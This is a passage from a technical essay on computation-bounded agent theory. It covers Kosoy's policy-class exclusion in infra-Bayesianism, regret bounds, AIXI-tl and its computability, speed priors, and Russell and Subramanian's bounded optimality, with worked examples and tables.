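The exclusion applies to policies, so every program that implements the count rule gets the same score, even one that searches the whole tree of possible futures before each pull. An agent that plans by exhaustive search could therefore satisfy the exclusion and still fail to finish its first plan on time.

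The designer therefore knows only that some fast program computes the chosen policy, and the theory does not supply that program. The designer also cannot always check whether a given piece of code computes a permitted policy, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether some fast program computes the same function.

A designer can get around this by starting from programs, attaching a clock to each one, and substituting a default action whenever the clock runs out. Every program with such a clock computes a permitted policy. But the clock limits the computation, and it would do so even without fuzzy beliefs.

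### A budget that grows with the horizon

Any finite stretch of behaviour fits in a lookup table, and a discounting agent's utility depends almost entirely on a finite stretch. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry all but a hundredth of the weight. For any policy, even one that solves puzzles no feasible program can solve, a table can list the policy's action for every history in those steps. A program can follow the table one step at a time, so it always answers quickly, and after step 459 it can do anything. Its utility differs from the original policy's by at most 0.01 in every environment. With four possible outcomes per step, the table has nearly $10^{276}$ entries.

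A limit on time per step therefore excludes many policies but hardly lowers the best utility available, because a program can look up the puzzle's answers in a giant table instead of solving it. The designer also has to limit the program's length. This is why the puzzle example assumed that no allowed program could store the answers.

Theorists usually want a looser limit than a fixed number of operations, such as polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. At a single value of $\gamma$, this limit excludes almost nothing, because a table covers nearly everything that matters. It becomes meaningful for a family of policies, one $\pi_\gamma$ for each $\gamma$, if time is measured against the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. That horizon is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A limit that grows with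 the cube of the horizon rises from a million operations to a billion, while the tree of futures up to the horizon grows from about $10^{60}$ endpoints to about $10^{602}$. The count rule needs about 8 bits of memory to reach the first horizon and 11 to reach the second.

A single program that takes $\gamma$ as an input should generate the whole family. Otherwise the designer could supply a separate table for each $\gamma$. (A polynomial cap on the length of each program would also prevent this.)

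The theory can accommodate families of policies, since its definition of learnability already lets the policy vary with $\gamma$. However, Kosoy's target $f(\pi,\mu)$ is defined for a single policy, so the designer has to choose a specific class $C_\gamma$ for each $\gamma$, with explicit limits on time and length. The belief then changes with $\gamma$.

David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, warns against hypotheses that mention $\gamma$. Suppose a hypothesis holds that a hot stove will burn the agent for half its expected lifetime and afterwards turn things to gold. Testing this takes half a lifetime, however long the lifetime is, so being more patient doesn't help. If the number of burns were fixed, the test would take only a small fraction of a patient enough agent's lifetime. The exclusion avoids this problem because changing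 $C_\gamma$ only changes which policies score 0, and makes no new claim about the world for the agent to test. Whether any family within the classes $C_\gamma$ can learn the hypotheses is still open, and depends on the caps.

### Guesses that never come to light

The exclusion relies on Murphy guessing the agent's policy correctly. In counterfactual mugging, each round has a good chance of exposing a wrong guess, but a wrong guess about an entire policy can more easily go undetected.

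The agent that always pulls the safe arm expects 0.6, but Murphy could guess that it will pull the safe arm for 1,000 steps and then solve every puzzle. The guessed policy lies outside $C$, so Murphy is free to choose an environment that gives no reward. The agent contradicts the guess at step 1,001 and collects its bonus. If the bonus is the maximum reward at every step from then on, this permitted policy scores about 0.00004 at $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of the 0.6 it should have scored.

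An infinite bonus would close this loophole, and so would the missing probability that replaces the bonus in the later version of the theory. Neither helps if Murphy instead guesses that the agent will pull the safe arm until it gives a reward and then solve every puzzle. Murphy again chooses the environment in which nothing ever gives a reward. The agent pulls the safe arm forever, so it never departs from the guessed policy. Without a contradiction there is no bonus, and the permitted policy scores 0, just like the solver. Murphy can do the same to every other permitted policy by guessing that the agent will follow it until something gives a reward. All policies then tie at 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

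In infra-Bayesian theory, a condition called pseudocausality rules out beliefs of this kind. The early post *belief functions and decision theory* uses functions that assign to each policy a set of generalised probability distributions over histories. Such a function is pseudocausal if every distribution in one policy's set also belongs to the set of any other policy that could have produced all the histories to which the distribution gives weight. How the agent would act in some other situation can then affect what happens to it only if that situation has a chance of arising.

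The exclusion breaks this condition. A history in which the safe arm never pays belongs to the set for the policy that would solve puzzles after a payment. The policy that always pulls the safe arm would produce the same history, but its set excludes that history because under the original belief the arm pays 0.6.

A smaller policy class would not help. If a permitted policy and an excluded one begin with the same action, and the possible observations are 0 and 1, then a third policy can copy the permitted one after a first observation of 0 and the excluded one after a 1. If the third policy is excluded, it behaves exactly like the permitted one when every observation is 0. If it is permitted, it behaves exactly like the excluded one when every observation is 1. Either way, an excluded policy and a permitted one produce the same history, so pseudocausality fails unless the original belief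 already allowed endless runs of 0s or 1s. A pseudocausal exclusion could therefore depend only on the agent's first action, so it could not enforce a time budget.

*Belief functions and decision theory* also covers hypotheses that lack the condition, by translating them into "surcausal" ones, in which a contradiction can count even if its probability is zero. Kosoy has since leaned towards not expecting agents to succeed in such cases. She argues that an agent ought to discard a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis ruled out, so it cannot learn to act well on a hypothesis that depends on what the agent would do after impossible events.

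The exclusion still works if the designer applies it directly to the scores, as in the formula with $f(\pi,\mu)$. But the exclusion then amounts to maximizing over $C$, and the agent cannot hold it as a belief about its environment.

### Finding the policy

The formula for the best permitted policy does not give a method for finding it. If programs are capped at 200 bits, there are about $3 \times 10^{60}$ to search, and scoring each one requires finding the worst environment for it. The exclusion cannot limit this search, even if the agent carries it out itself, because a program that spends a century looking for the best policy in $C$ and then follows it still computes a permitted policy.

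Selecting a policy is hard even without an exclusion. Matolcsi notes that finding the policy that does best on average under a prior is usually intractable, whether the hypotheses are ordinary environments or incomplete ones. He therefore prefers theorems that hold for every low-regret policy, since a real algorithm might achieve low regret but will hardly ever be exactly optimal.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* separately requires that selecting a policy be computationally feasible. Kosoy is looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and makes it feasible to find a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis. One version of the feasibility requirement is that the search should take time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description. She also wants a computationally feasible learning algorithm with a good regret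 bound.

No known prior meets all these requirements. Efficient algorithms exist for worlds with few states, but a world of 100 objects with two states each has about $10^{30}$ states, so a description of it has to use its structure. One language that Kosoy proposes, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large worlds out of parts that do not interact and processes that run on different timescales. An algorithm can find the best policy for such a world in time polynomial in the length of its description. Restricting the hypotheses in this way limits the computation needed to select a policy, without excluding any policy. Kosoy adds that imposing resource limits on arbitrary programs is a poor way to describe worlds, perhaps because the limits are unrelated to how the programs fit together.

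### A different benchmark

The exclusion does change the standard against which regret is measured. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent with limited computation can usually approximate the best policy for a prior only if every hypothesis in that prior has a near-optimal policy the agent can run. The puzzle world has no such policy, so a designer would normally have to leave it out of the prior. The designer can keep it in if regret is measured against the best permitted policy.

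Suppose the puzzles may be hard, as before, or easy enough for a cheap program, and that the agent cannot tell which by looking at them. It tries the cheap program on the first puzzle. If the answer is right it carries on, and if not it pulls the safe arm from then on. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this gives:

| World | Best policy | Best permitted policy | This agent | Ordinary regret | Regret against best permitted |
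|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard puzzles | 1 | 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0.006 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the values in the last column go to zero in both worlds, while ordinary regret in the hard world stays at about 0.4. This agent therefore learns both hypotheses under the restricted benchmark, although no agent within the computational limit could learn the pair under the ordinary definition.

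The new benchmark does not always help. In the two-lever problem, an agent without memory can always pull left or always pull right, and each policy earns 0.8 in one of the two environments. If the environments are separate hypotheses, the restricted benchmark is still 0.8 for both, and tossing a fair coin still has a regret of 0.3. If the designer merges them into one incomplete hypothesis, the benchmark falls to 0.5, the most that an agent without memory can guarantee, so tossing a coin has no regret even though it still earns 0.5.

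An incomplete hypothesis can also partly replace the exclusion. Suppose the hypothesis specifies only that the safe arm gives a reward of 0.6, and leaves open the reward for answering a puzzle. The best guaranteed value is then 0.6, and an agent within the compute budget can reach it without any restriction on policies. But the hypothesis omits the fact that right answers give a reward of 1. The exclusion keeps this fact in the belief, so a designer who acquires a faster machine only has to enlarge $C$.

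### Regret bounds for robust decisions

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds in a setting that has room for a policy class, though they do not use it to limit computation. Their agent makes $T$ decisions, and the benchmark is the best worst-case reward over the set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions that a model $M$ allows for each decision $a$,

$$\max_{a} \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] .$$

A decision can be a whole policy for one episode, such as a single delivery by a robot. If the designer restricts the agent to policies that need little computation within each episode, the benchmark becomes the best of those policies. In Appel and Kosoy's application to episodes, a policy may depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken.

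Their algorithm forecasts the outcome of every decision in each round. It then randomises among the decisions so as to keep regret low on the models that resemble the forecast, and drops models whose accumulated error is too large. Its regret is at most

$$2T \,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta .$$

The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ measures how much reward the agent may have to give up per round on models it cannot yet distinguish from the forecast. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the square root of the average forecasting error per round, so it shrinks as the agent learns. The term $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which the forecasts overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the probability that the forecasting bounds fail.

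For episodes of $H$ steps in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where an adversary chooses each transition from an allowed set, the resulting bound is

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Leaving the logarithms aside, a hundred times as many episodes multiplies the new bound by 10 and the old one by about 22. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal here. If regret is measured against the best action in hindsight, as is usual in adversarial reinforcement learning, then in some of these problems it has to grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Measuring it against the maximin value avoids this.

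The algorithm behind the bound is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its growth in $T$. Their general-purpose forecaster, which handles a finite list of models, shows why learning from little data can still take a lot of computation. It is another prediction market, with one bettor for each model and an extra pessimistic bettor who profits when the forecasts are too hopeful. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total forecasting error for $N$ models is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. If each model has a 30-bit description, there are about a billion models, and the bound for $\delta = 0.01$ is only about 26. But the forecaster has to update about a billion bettors in every round. One more bit of description adds about 0.7 to the error bound and doubles the number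 of models. Even if the policy chosen for an episode took very little computation to run, the agent would still need all this computation to choose it.

### A working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles problems in which no state carries over from one round to the next. It represents its belief as a list of the corners of a set, much as a polygon can be described by its vertices. Each corner consists of a weighted probability distribution and the value carried over from branches that the agent's observations ruled out. An update moves the corners but never creates new ones, so the list stays finite.

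In each round, the agent scores a finite list of candidate policies by their worst case and chooses the best. This restricts the policy class in practice, but only because a continuous range of policies was divided into a grid, regardless of how much computation each policy takes to run.

When the belief contains only ordinary probabilities, the agent matches a Bayesian one exactly. Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects the agent to take only that one. The agent chooses optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

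The most informative test uses two arms. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in this comparison always choose the arm that looks best.

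| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Its prior that the world is risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times the Bayesian's, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times instead of once. Aryal and colleagues report this result and acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows linearly with time. Part of the reason is that the agent's belief puts safe and risky worlds into one incomplete hypothesis, so the agent only tries to match what it could guarantee in both.

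### How much a regret bound guarantees

Even vanishing regret may be a weaker guarantee than it appears. Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory improved on its classical counterpart. He credits Kosoy with proving that some broad classes of incomplete hypotheses are learnable, including worlds with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He worries about what an agent that has learned such a class may do in a world outside it.

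In his example, one action always leads to more loss than the other, and one of two observations adds even more loss. A policy takes the higher-loss action while the observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the other action when the pattern first breaks. Suppose each of the agent's hypotheses only restricts the probability of each observation to a range that does not depend on the past. If that range makes a long alternation unlikely, the policy loses little. If Murphy can arrange a long alternation, he can do more damage by showing the bad observation every time. The policy therefore has vanishing regret on every hypothesis, but in a real environment that happens to alternate, it takes the higher-loss action forever.

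Restricting the agent to policies that need little computation would not prevent this, because the policy only has to remember the last observation and whether the pattern has broken.

Richer hypotheses prevent some of these failures. Matolcsi considers a sequence that has the bad observation only at square-free positions, those not divisible by any perfect square above 1. None of the finite-state hypotheses generates this sequence, but one of them can require the good observation at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the other positions open. Murphy could then show the bad observation at about 67% of positions, compared with about 61% in the square-free sequence. If following the square-free sequence tricks the agent into a harmful action at every step, Murphy gains more from the trick than from the extra 6 percentage points. An agent that has learned this partial hypothesis therefore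 cannot make that mistake.

Matolcsi also described an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If it then has more good luck, such as good weather, than its hypotheses can explain, the regret bound no longer ensures that it will stay away from the stove. Kosoy replied that touching the stove would be exploration, which learning requires. A natural algorithm follows the best policy under some hypothesis that still fits the evidence, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy under one of those hypotheses. Matolcsi answered that the agent had already done its exploring, and that it was odd for good weather to cancel what it had learned.

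Kosoy accepted that the regret bound does not rule this out, and looked for a stronger condition that would. She first proposed requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the world contains a little noise. She withdrew the proposal because two incomplete hypotheses can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep testing the stove, since touching it might always turn out to have a hidden benefit.

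She was more optimistic about computation. She thought a universal prior restricted to bounded programs would nearly be good enough, and that it is intractable "only" because some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. She took deep learning's success across many domains as a sign that some prior is both rich and tractable. This is a conjecture, and nobody has yet produced one.

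### Computation inside the theory

Computation enters the exclusion only through the designer's definition of $C$. Kosoy has proposed two designs in which the agent itself has to take computation into account. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the first, a metacognitive agent. Besides its ordinary actions and observations, this agent can run any program and observe the output. Kosoy originally called this Turing reinforcement learning, but dropped the name because reinforcement learning theory assumes that agents can recover from their mistakes, and metacognitive agents are partly meant for worlds where they cannot.

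Such an agent can learn about computations the same way it learns about the world. Kosoy gives an example in which the world follows a short program $P_1$ that takes a long time to run. The agent needs few observations to learn this, because $P_1$ is simple, but it cannot run $P_1$ fast enough to benefit. A much longer program $P_2$ gives the same outputs quickly. Learning directly that the world follows $P_2$ would take far more observations, because $P_2$ is complicated. Instead, the agent can run programs in its spare time to learn that $P_1$ and $P_2$ agree, then use $P_2$ to act.

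In the puzzle world, an agent of this kind could start a solver, find that the answer arrives too late, and go back to the safe arm. It would learn the time limit from events that occur. Because this limit does not exist only in the definition of $C$, it is not the kind that Murphy exploits by guessing about unreached histories.

A metacognitive agent could even hold the hypothesis that the world was drawn from a universal prior. Using that hypothesis requires knowing what vast numbers of programs output, which no agent can compute. The agent would instead use its beliefs about those outputs and improve its plans as the beliefs improve. These beliefs must be incomplete, because no hypothesis within the agent's computational limits describes all programs correctly. The design also assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so that the agent can experiment freely.

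Efficient learning about arbitrary programs is still a research problem. Kosoy suggests starting with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an automaton if they can run it on inputs they choose and, whenever they propose a wrong description, are given an input on which it fails. The number of queries they need is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton.

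Kosoy's other design separates finding a policy from running it, using a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller. During training, the Learner sends programs to the Simulator and analyzes their outputs, without access to outside observations. After a training period of length $\tau$, it passes a program to the Controller, which runs it in real time, taking in observations and choosing actions. The computation needed to select a policy is therefore done during training, and the Controller does the computation needed to run it.

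The standard for learning is that the agent's excess loss, averaged over every training length up to $N$, must go to zero as $N$ grows. The excess for each length is the agent's loss minus the lowest loss it could have achieved by choosing differently at the last moment, given everything the Learner had done before. The Learner must be able to randomise, because otherwise Murphy could make computations behave differently in exactly the cases the Learner is going to test.

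Kosoy expects the amount of training needed to depend partly on how long it takes to run the computations that would test a hypothesis. A hypothesis about programs that never halt may be impossible to test, and the standard does not require the agent to learn it. She assumes that the Simulator can run anything and that, given long enough training, any program that halts will do so comparatively quickly. The basic definition sets no explicit time budget for the Controller, although she allows for a version in which its resources grow with $\tau$. The proposal states what a Learner should achieve but gives no algorithm for achieving it.

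## Choosing among programs of bounded length and running time

A designer who uses Kosoy's exclusion still has to find a program for the best permitted policy. Two older theories choose among programs instead of policies. Marcus Hutter's AIXI-tl tries every program up to a certain length and stops any that takes too long. In Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's bounded optimality, the goal is to find the program that would do best on a particular machine.

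### Limiting the hypotheses

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) outlines a computable counterpart to AIXI, the agent that acts optimally for the universal prior. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes two attempts at such a counterpart.

The first attempt restricts the agent's hypotheses. It keeps only the environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute within $t$ steps, and favours short programs as the universal prior does. The agent then plans by comparing every possible future up to its horizon. With $A$ possible actions, $E$ possible observations and a horizon of $h$ steps, choosing a single action takes on the order of

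$$(A E)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

steps. The factor $(AE)^h$ counts the possible futures and $2^l$ counts the programs. For the two levers, with a horizon of 20 pulls, $l = 40$ and $t$ equal to one million, this comes to about $10^{30}$ steps.

Hutter thought the result was not worth the effort. In chess, for example, this agent would beat any program that searches every line of play within $t$ steps, but such programs play very badly. The comparison excludes useful programs, which also save the results of earlier work.

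### AIXI-tl

Hutter's second attempt, AIXI-tl, restricts the policies but not the hypotheses. In each interaction cycle, it runs all programs of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps each and takes the action that the best one proposes. "Best" still means best under the full universal mixture $\xi$, which includes environments that no fast program can simulate.

A program's value under $\xi$ is not computable, so AIXI-tl needs another way to compare programs. Hutter has each program output an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve from then on. AIXI-tl follows the program with the highest estimate.

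Without some check, a useless program could win every time by outputting an enormous estimate. Hutter therefore requires that a program never overrate itself. If $w^p(h)$ is the estimate that program $p$ outputs after history $h$, then

$$w^p(h) \le V_\xi^p(h) \quad \text{for every history } h .$$

He calls a program that satisfies this inequality a valid approximation. AIXI-tl accepts a program only if a formal proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that the inequality always holds. It needs a proof because the right-hand side is incomputable.

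Such proofs exist because a finite computation can establish a lower bound on AIXI's value. Running more of the environment programs for longer can only raise the bound. If the limits on running time, program length and proof length are large enough, some valid program therefore comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

The two levers show how the test works. Suppose that $\xi$ contained only $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$, with equal weight, and that each program always outputs the same estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$:

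| Program | Estimate | Lowest true value after any history | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule | 0.79 | 0.792 | yes |
| Count rule | 0 | 0.792 | yes |
| Always pull left | 0.5 | just above 0.2 | no |
| Always pull left | 0.2 | just above 0.2 | yes |

Always pulling left is worth 0.5 at the start, but if the left lever fails on the first pull, the true value drops to 0.32 and an estimate of 0.5 is too high. The count rule with an estimate of 0 passes the test but is never chosen. AIXI-tl follows the count rule with an estimate of 0.79.

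AIXI-tl first goes through every string of $l_P$ bits, keeps those that are valid proofs, and collects the programs they certify. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits and sets a time limit per step for the rest. If a program runs out of time, its estimate for that step becomes 0. At each step, AIXI-tl runs every remaining program on the history so far, takes the action with the highest estimate, and records what happens. Each program can continue from its earlier work.

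### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter proves that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the limits on length, time and proof. By this he means that AIXI-tl's estimate is at least as high as the other program's after every history.

The theorem compares estimates, which can differ from rewards. Suppose AIXI-tl has accepted only two programs. One always pulls left and estimates 0.2. The other is the count rule, which estimates 0.79 before the first pull and 0 afterwards. AIXI-tl follows the count rule for the first pull, which is left, and then switches to the program that always pulls left. It earns 0.5 on average, although its first estimate was 0.79 and neither program ever overestimated its own expected reward. Higher limits would admit a version of the count rule with steadier estimates, but the theorem does not guarantee that any given limits are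 high enough.

Hutter acknowledges other gaps. A program may act well but take too long to justify its actions with a high value estimate. He doubts that good decisions often lack any justification, but accepts that the justification might not yield a bound on value. Also, some valid programs have no short proof of validity, or no proof at all.

A program must also be able to carry on from a situation other programs created. The count rule does this easily because it can update its count from any pull, whichever program chose it. Taking over another player's strategy halfway through a chess game is much harder. Hutter expected less trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, since a better program can take over at the start of the next one.

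### The cost of choosing

AIXI-tl takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ computing steps to choose each action. If $l$ is 40 bits and $t$ is one million, there are about $10^{12}$ programs, and running them all takes about $10^{18}$ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 35 years to choose one action, while the chosen program alone would run in at most a thousandth of a second. Forty bits is only enough for five characters of ordinary text, and each extra bit doubles the time.

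The setup takes far more steps, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. A proof about a program normally has to include the program, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$. Even if $l_P$ were only 100 bits, which is unrealistically low, the setup would take about $10^{34}$ steps, as many as choosing $10^{16}$ actions.

Hutter's limits on length and running time apply to the programs that AIXI-tl chooses among, not to AIXI-tl itself. AIXI-tl could satisfy the length limit, because its own length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, but it exceeds the time limit by a factor of about $2^l$. It can also switch to a different program at every step, so the policy it follows overall may be one that no program within the limits computes.

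Hutter mentions another construction that removes the factor $2^l$ but adds an even larger fixed amount of computation. More than two decades later, *From AGI to ASI* still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Hutter called AIXI "only asymptotically computable" in 2003, meaning that a program could approach AIXI's choices but never confirm that it had reached them. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI as Hutter had defined it is not even asymptotically computable.

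They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how far they lie beyond an ordinary computer. At the level $\Delta^0_1$, a program gives the right answer and stops. At $\Delta^0_2$, a program may keep revising its answer and must eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has done so. Problems at this level are limit computable. At $\Delta^0_3$, the program would also need an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it which programs eventually halt. For an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter prove these upper limits:

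| Agent | With Hutter's original definition of value | With a revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| AIXI, to within $\varepsilon$ of optimal | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Optimal to within $\varepsilon$ in a known computable environment | $\Delta^0_1$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |

Much of the difficulty comes from ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, AIXI may take either, but better and better estimates of the two values never prove they are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss $\varepsilon$ can avoid this problem by estimating each value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and taking the action with the higher estimate.

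The rest of the difficulty comes from environment programs that stop producing observations. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives a total reward of 0.01 but keeps the environment going. The original AIXI chooses the second action. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent using it chooses the first. The revised definition is also easier to compute, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses it throughout.

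No refinement of this kind can make AIXI itself computable, as Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then there would be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent departs from it. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight $w$ in the universal prior. In this environment, AIXI would come to assign almost no value to following its own policy, but a value of at least $w$ to departing from it. It would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption. AIXI-tl is computable, so it cannot be optimal for the full mixture over an infinite horizon, however high its limits are.

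A program for $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI approaches the right choice but can take arbitrarily long to do so. AIXI-tl finishes every step within a known time, but its estimate is guaranteed only to be at least as high as those of the programs it accepted.

### Weighting programs by speed

A theorist can also favour fast hypotheses without a strict cutoff. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives more weight to hypotheses that take less time to compute. As data accumulate, only the fastest distributions that explain them continue to matter. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces a related prior, $S_{Kt}$, which divides the usual weight of a program by its running time. A program of $n$ bits that takes $t$ steps gets a weight of

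$$\frac{2^{-n}}{t} .$$

Doubling the running time therefore has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 110-bit program that takes a thousand.

When a polynomial-time program generates the data, predictions based on $S_{Kt}$ have a loss bound only a logarithmic factor worse than the bound for the universal prior. No such bound is known for Schmidhuber's prior except when the data come from a similar prior. However, the known method for computing $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time, while Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* also proves that no method can compute $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time.

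Restricting an agent's policies limits what it can do but, unlike restricting its hypotheses, does not change what it expects. In Hutter's encryption example, an agent sees a public key and a message encrypted with it, and earns a reward for recovering the original text. The rule for recovering the text has a short description, so AIXI can learn it from very little data. Applying the rule means factoring a large number, which takes far too long, but AIXI ignores computing time.

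If the agent's hypotheses include only fast programs, none of them can compute the text from the encrypted message and the key, so the agent treats the text as random unless it finds some other pattern. AIXI-tl keeps the slow hypothesis that decrypts the message in $\xi$, so a program that decrypted messages in time would have a high value. But for a large enough key, no program within AIXI-tl's limits can do this, so it has to choose among programs with lower values.

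Restricting hypotheses, however, can make a policy's value computable, which restricting policies cannot do. The agent in Hutter's first attempt could calculate values directly, though this took a great deal of computation. AIXI-tl needs proofs because the values remain incomputable.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid a universal prior by starting from a particular machine, a set of environments with known probabilities, and a utility function. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, a bounded-optimal program is

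$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) ,$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility when $M$ runs $l$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$.

They contrast this with three other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking, but in chess it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best series of computations for each decision, but choosing the computations also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

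Bounded optimality counts everything the program does while it runs, including deciding what to compute. That includes AIXI-tl's whole search, so on an ordinary computer AIXI-tl would score no better than a program that does nothing for decades. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly includes selecting computations and updating beliefs in the work an agent has to do.

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the postal code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and quality, which is the average utility of following its recommendation. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces utility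 by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total reduction.

An unpredictable deadline makes it useful to run several procedures in turn and, when the deadline comes, use the best result so far. Suppose there are three:

| Procedure | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| $r_2$ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| $r_3$ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

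The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives a result of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. This sequence has a value of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and no other sequence does better. Running $r_3$ alone has a value of only 0.21, because it finishes before the deadline 30% of the time.

In a simulation with 40 recognition networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the most productive speed, with no extra computing power. Each network is either in the sequence or not, and the best order is from lowest to highest quality, so there are $2^{40}$ possible sequences. AIXI-tl has about as many candidates when $l$ is 40 bits. But Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones, which takes only about 1.3 million comparisons. This works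 because the qualities and running times are known and the value of a sequence is a simple sum.

### Deadlines nobody knows

The best program can change completely if the machine gets slightly faster or the deadlines slightly shorter. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in the speed of the machine. A program $l$ meets this standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

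$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) .$$

Here $V^*$ is a program's lowest value across all environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. Computer scientists use a similar standard when they call a sorting algorithm optimal up to a constant factor, and Russell and Subramanian show that this standard is a special case of their own. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine rather than give the program more time, because a program facing a deadline cannot take longer.

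A single program can meet this standard for every distribution of deadlines. It runs a series of programs designed for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. None of the three procedures above finishes within 1 second, $r_1$ is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and $r_3$ is best for 8. The universal program therefore starts by running $r_1$, $r_1$ again, and then $r_3$.

On the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16, because it wastes time repeating $r_1$ and never finishes $r_3$ before the last possible deadline. On a machine four times as fast, it has a result of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, and is worth about 0.55. At every moment, its result is at least as good as that of the best sequence on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the faster machine. The best sequence would be worth about 0.58 on that machine, so not knowing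 the distribution of deadlines lowers the universal program's value by only about 0.03.

The factor of 4 comes from doubling twice. Suppose a rival program has $t$ seconds on the original machine. The first deadline in the series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$. All the programs up to and including the one with that deadline together take less than twice that deadline, and so less than $4t$. On a machine four times as fast, they finish within $t$ seconds. If the programs are only optimal up to a constant factor, that factor multiplies the 4.

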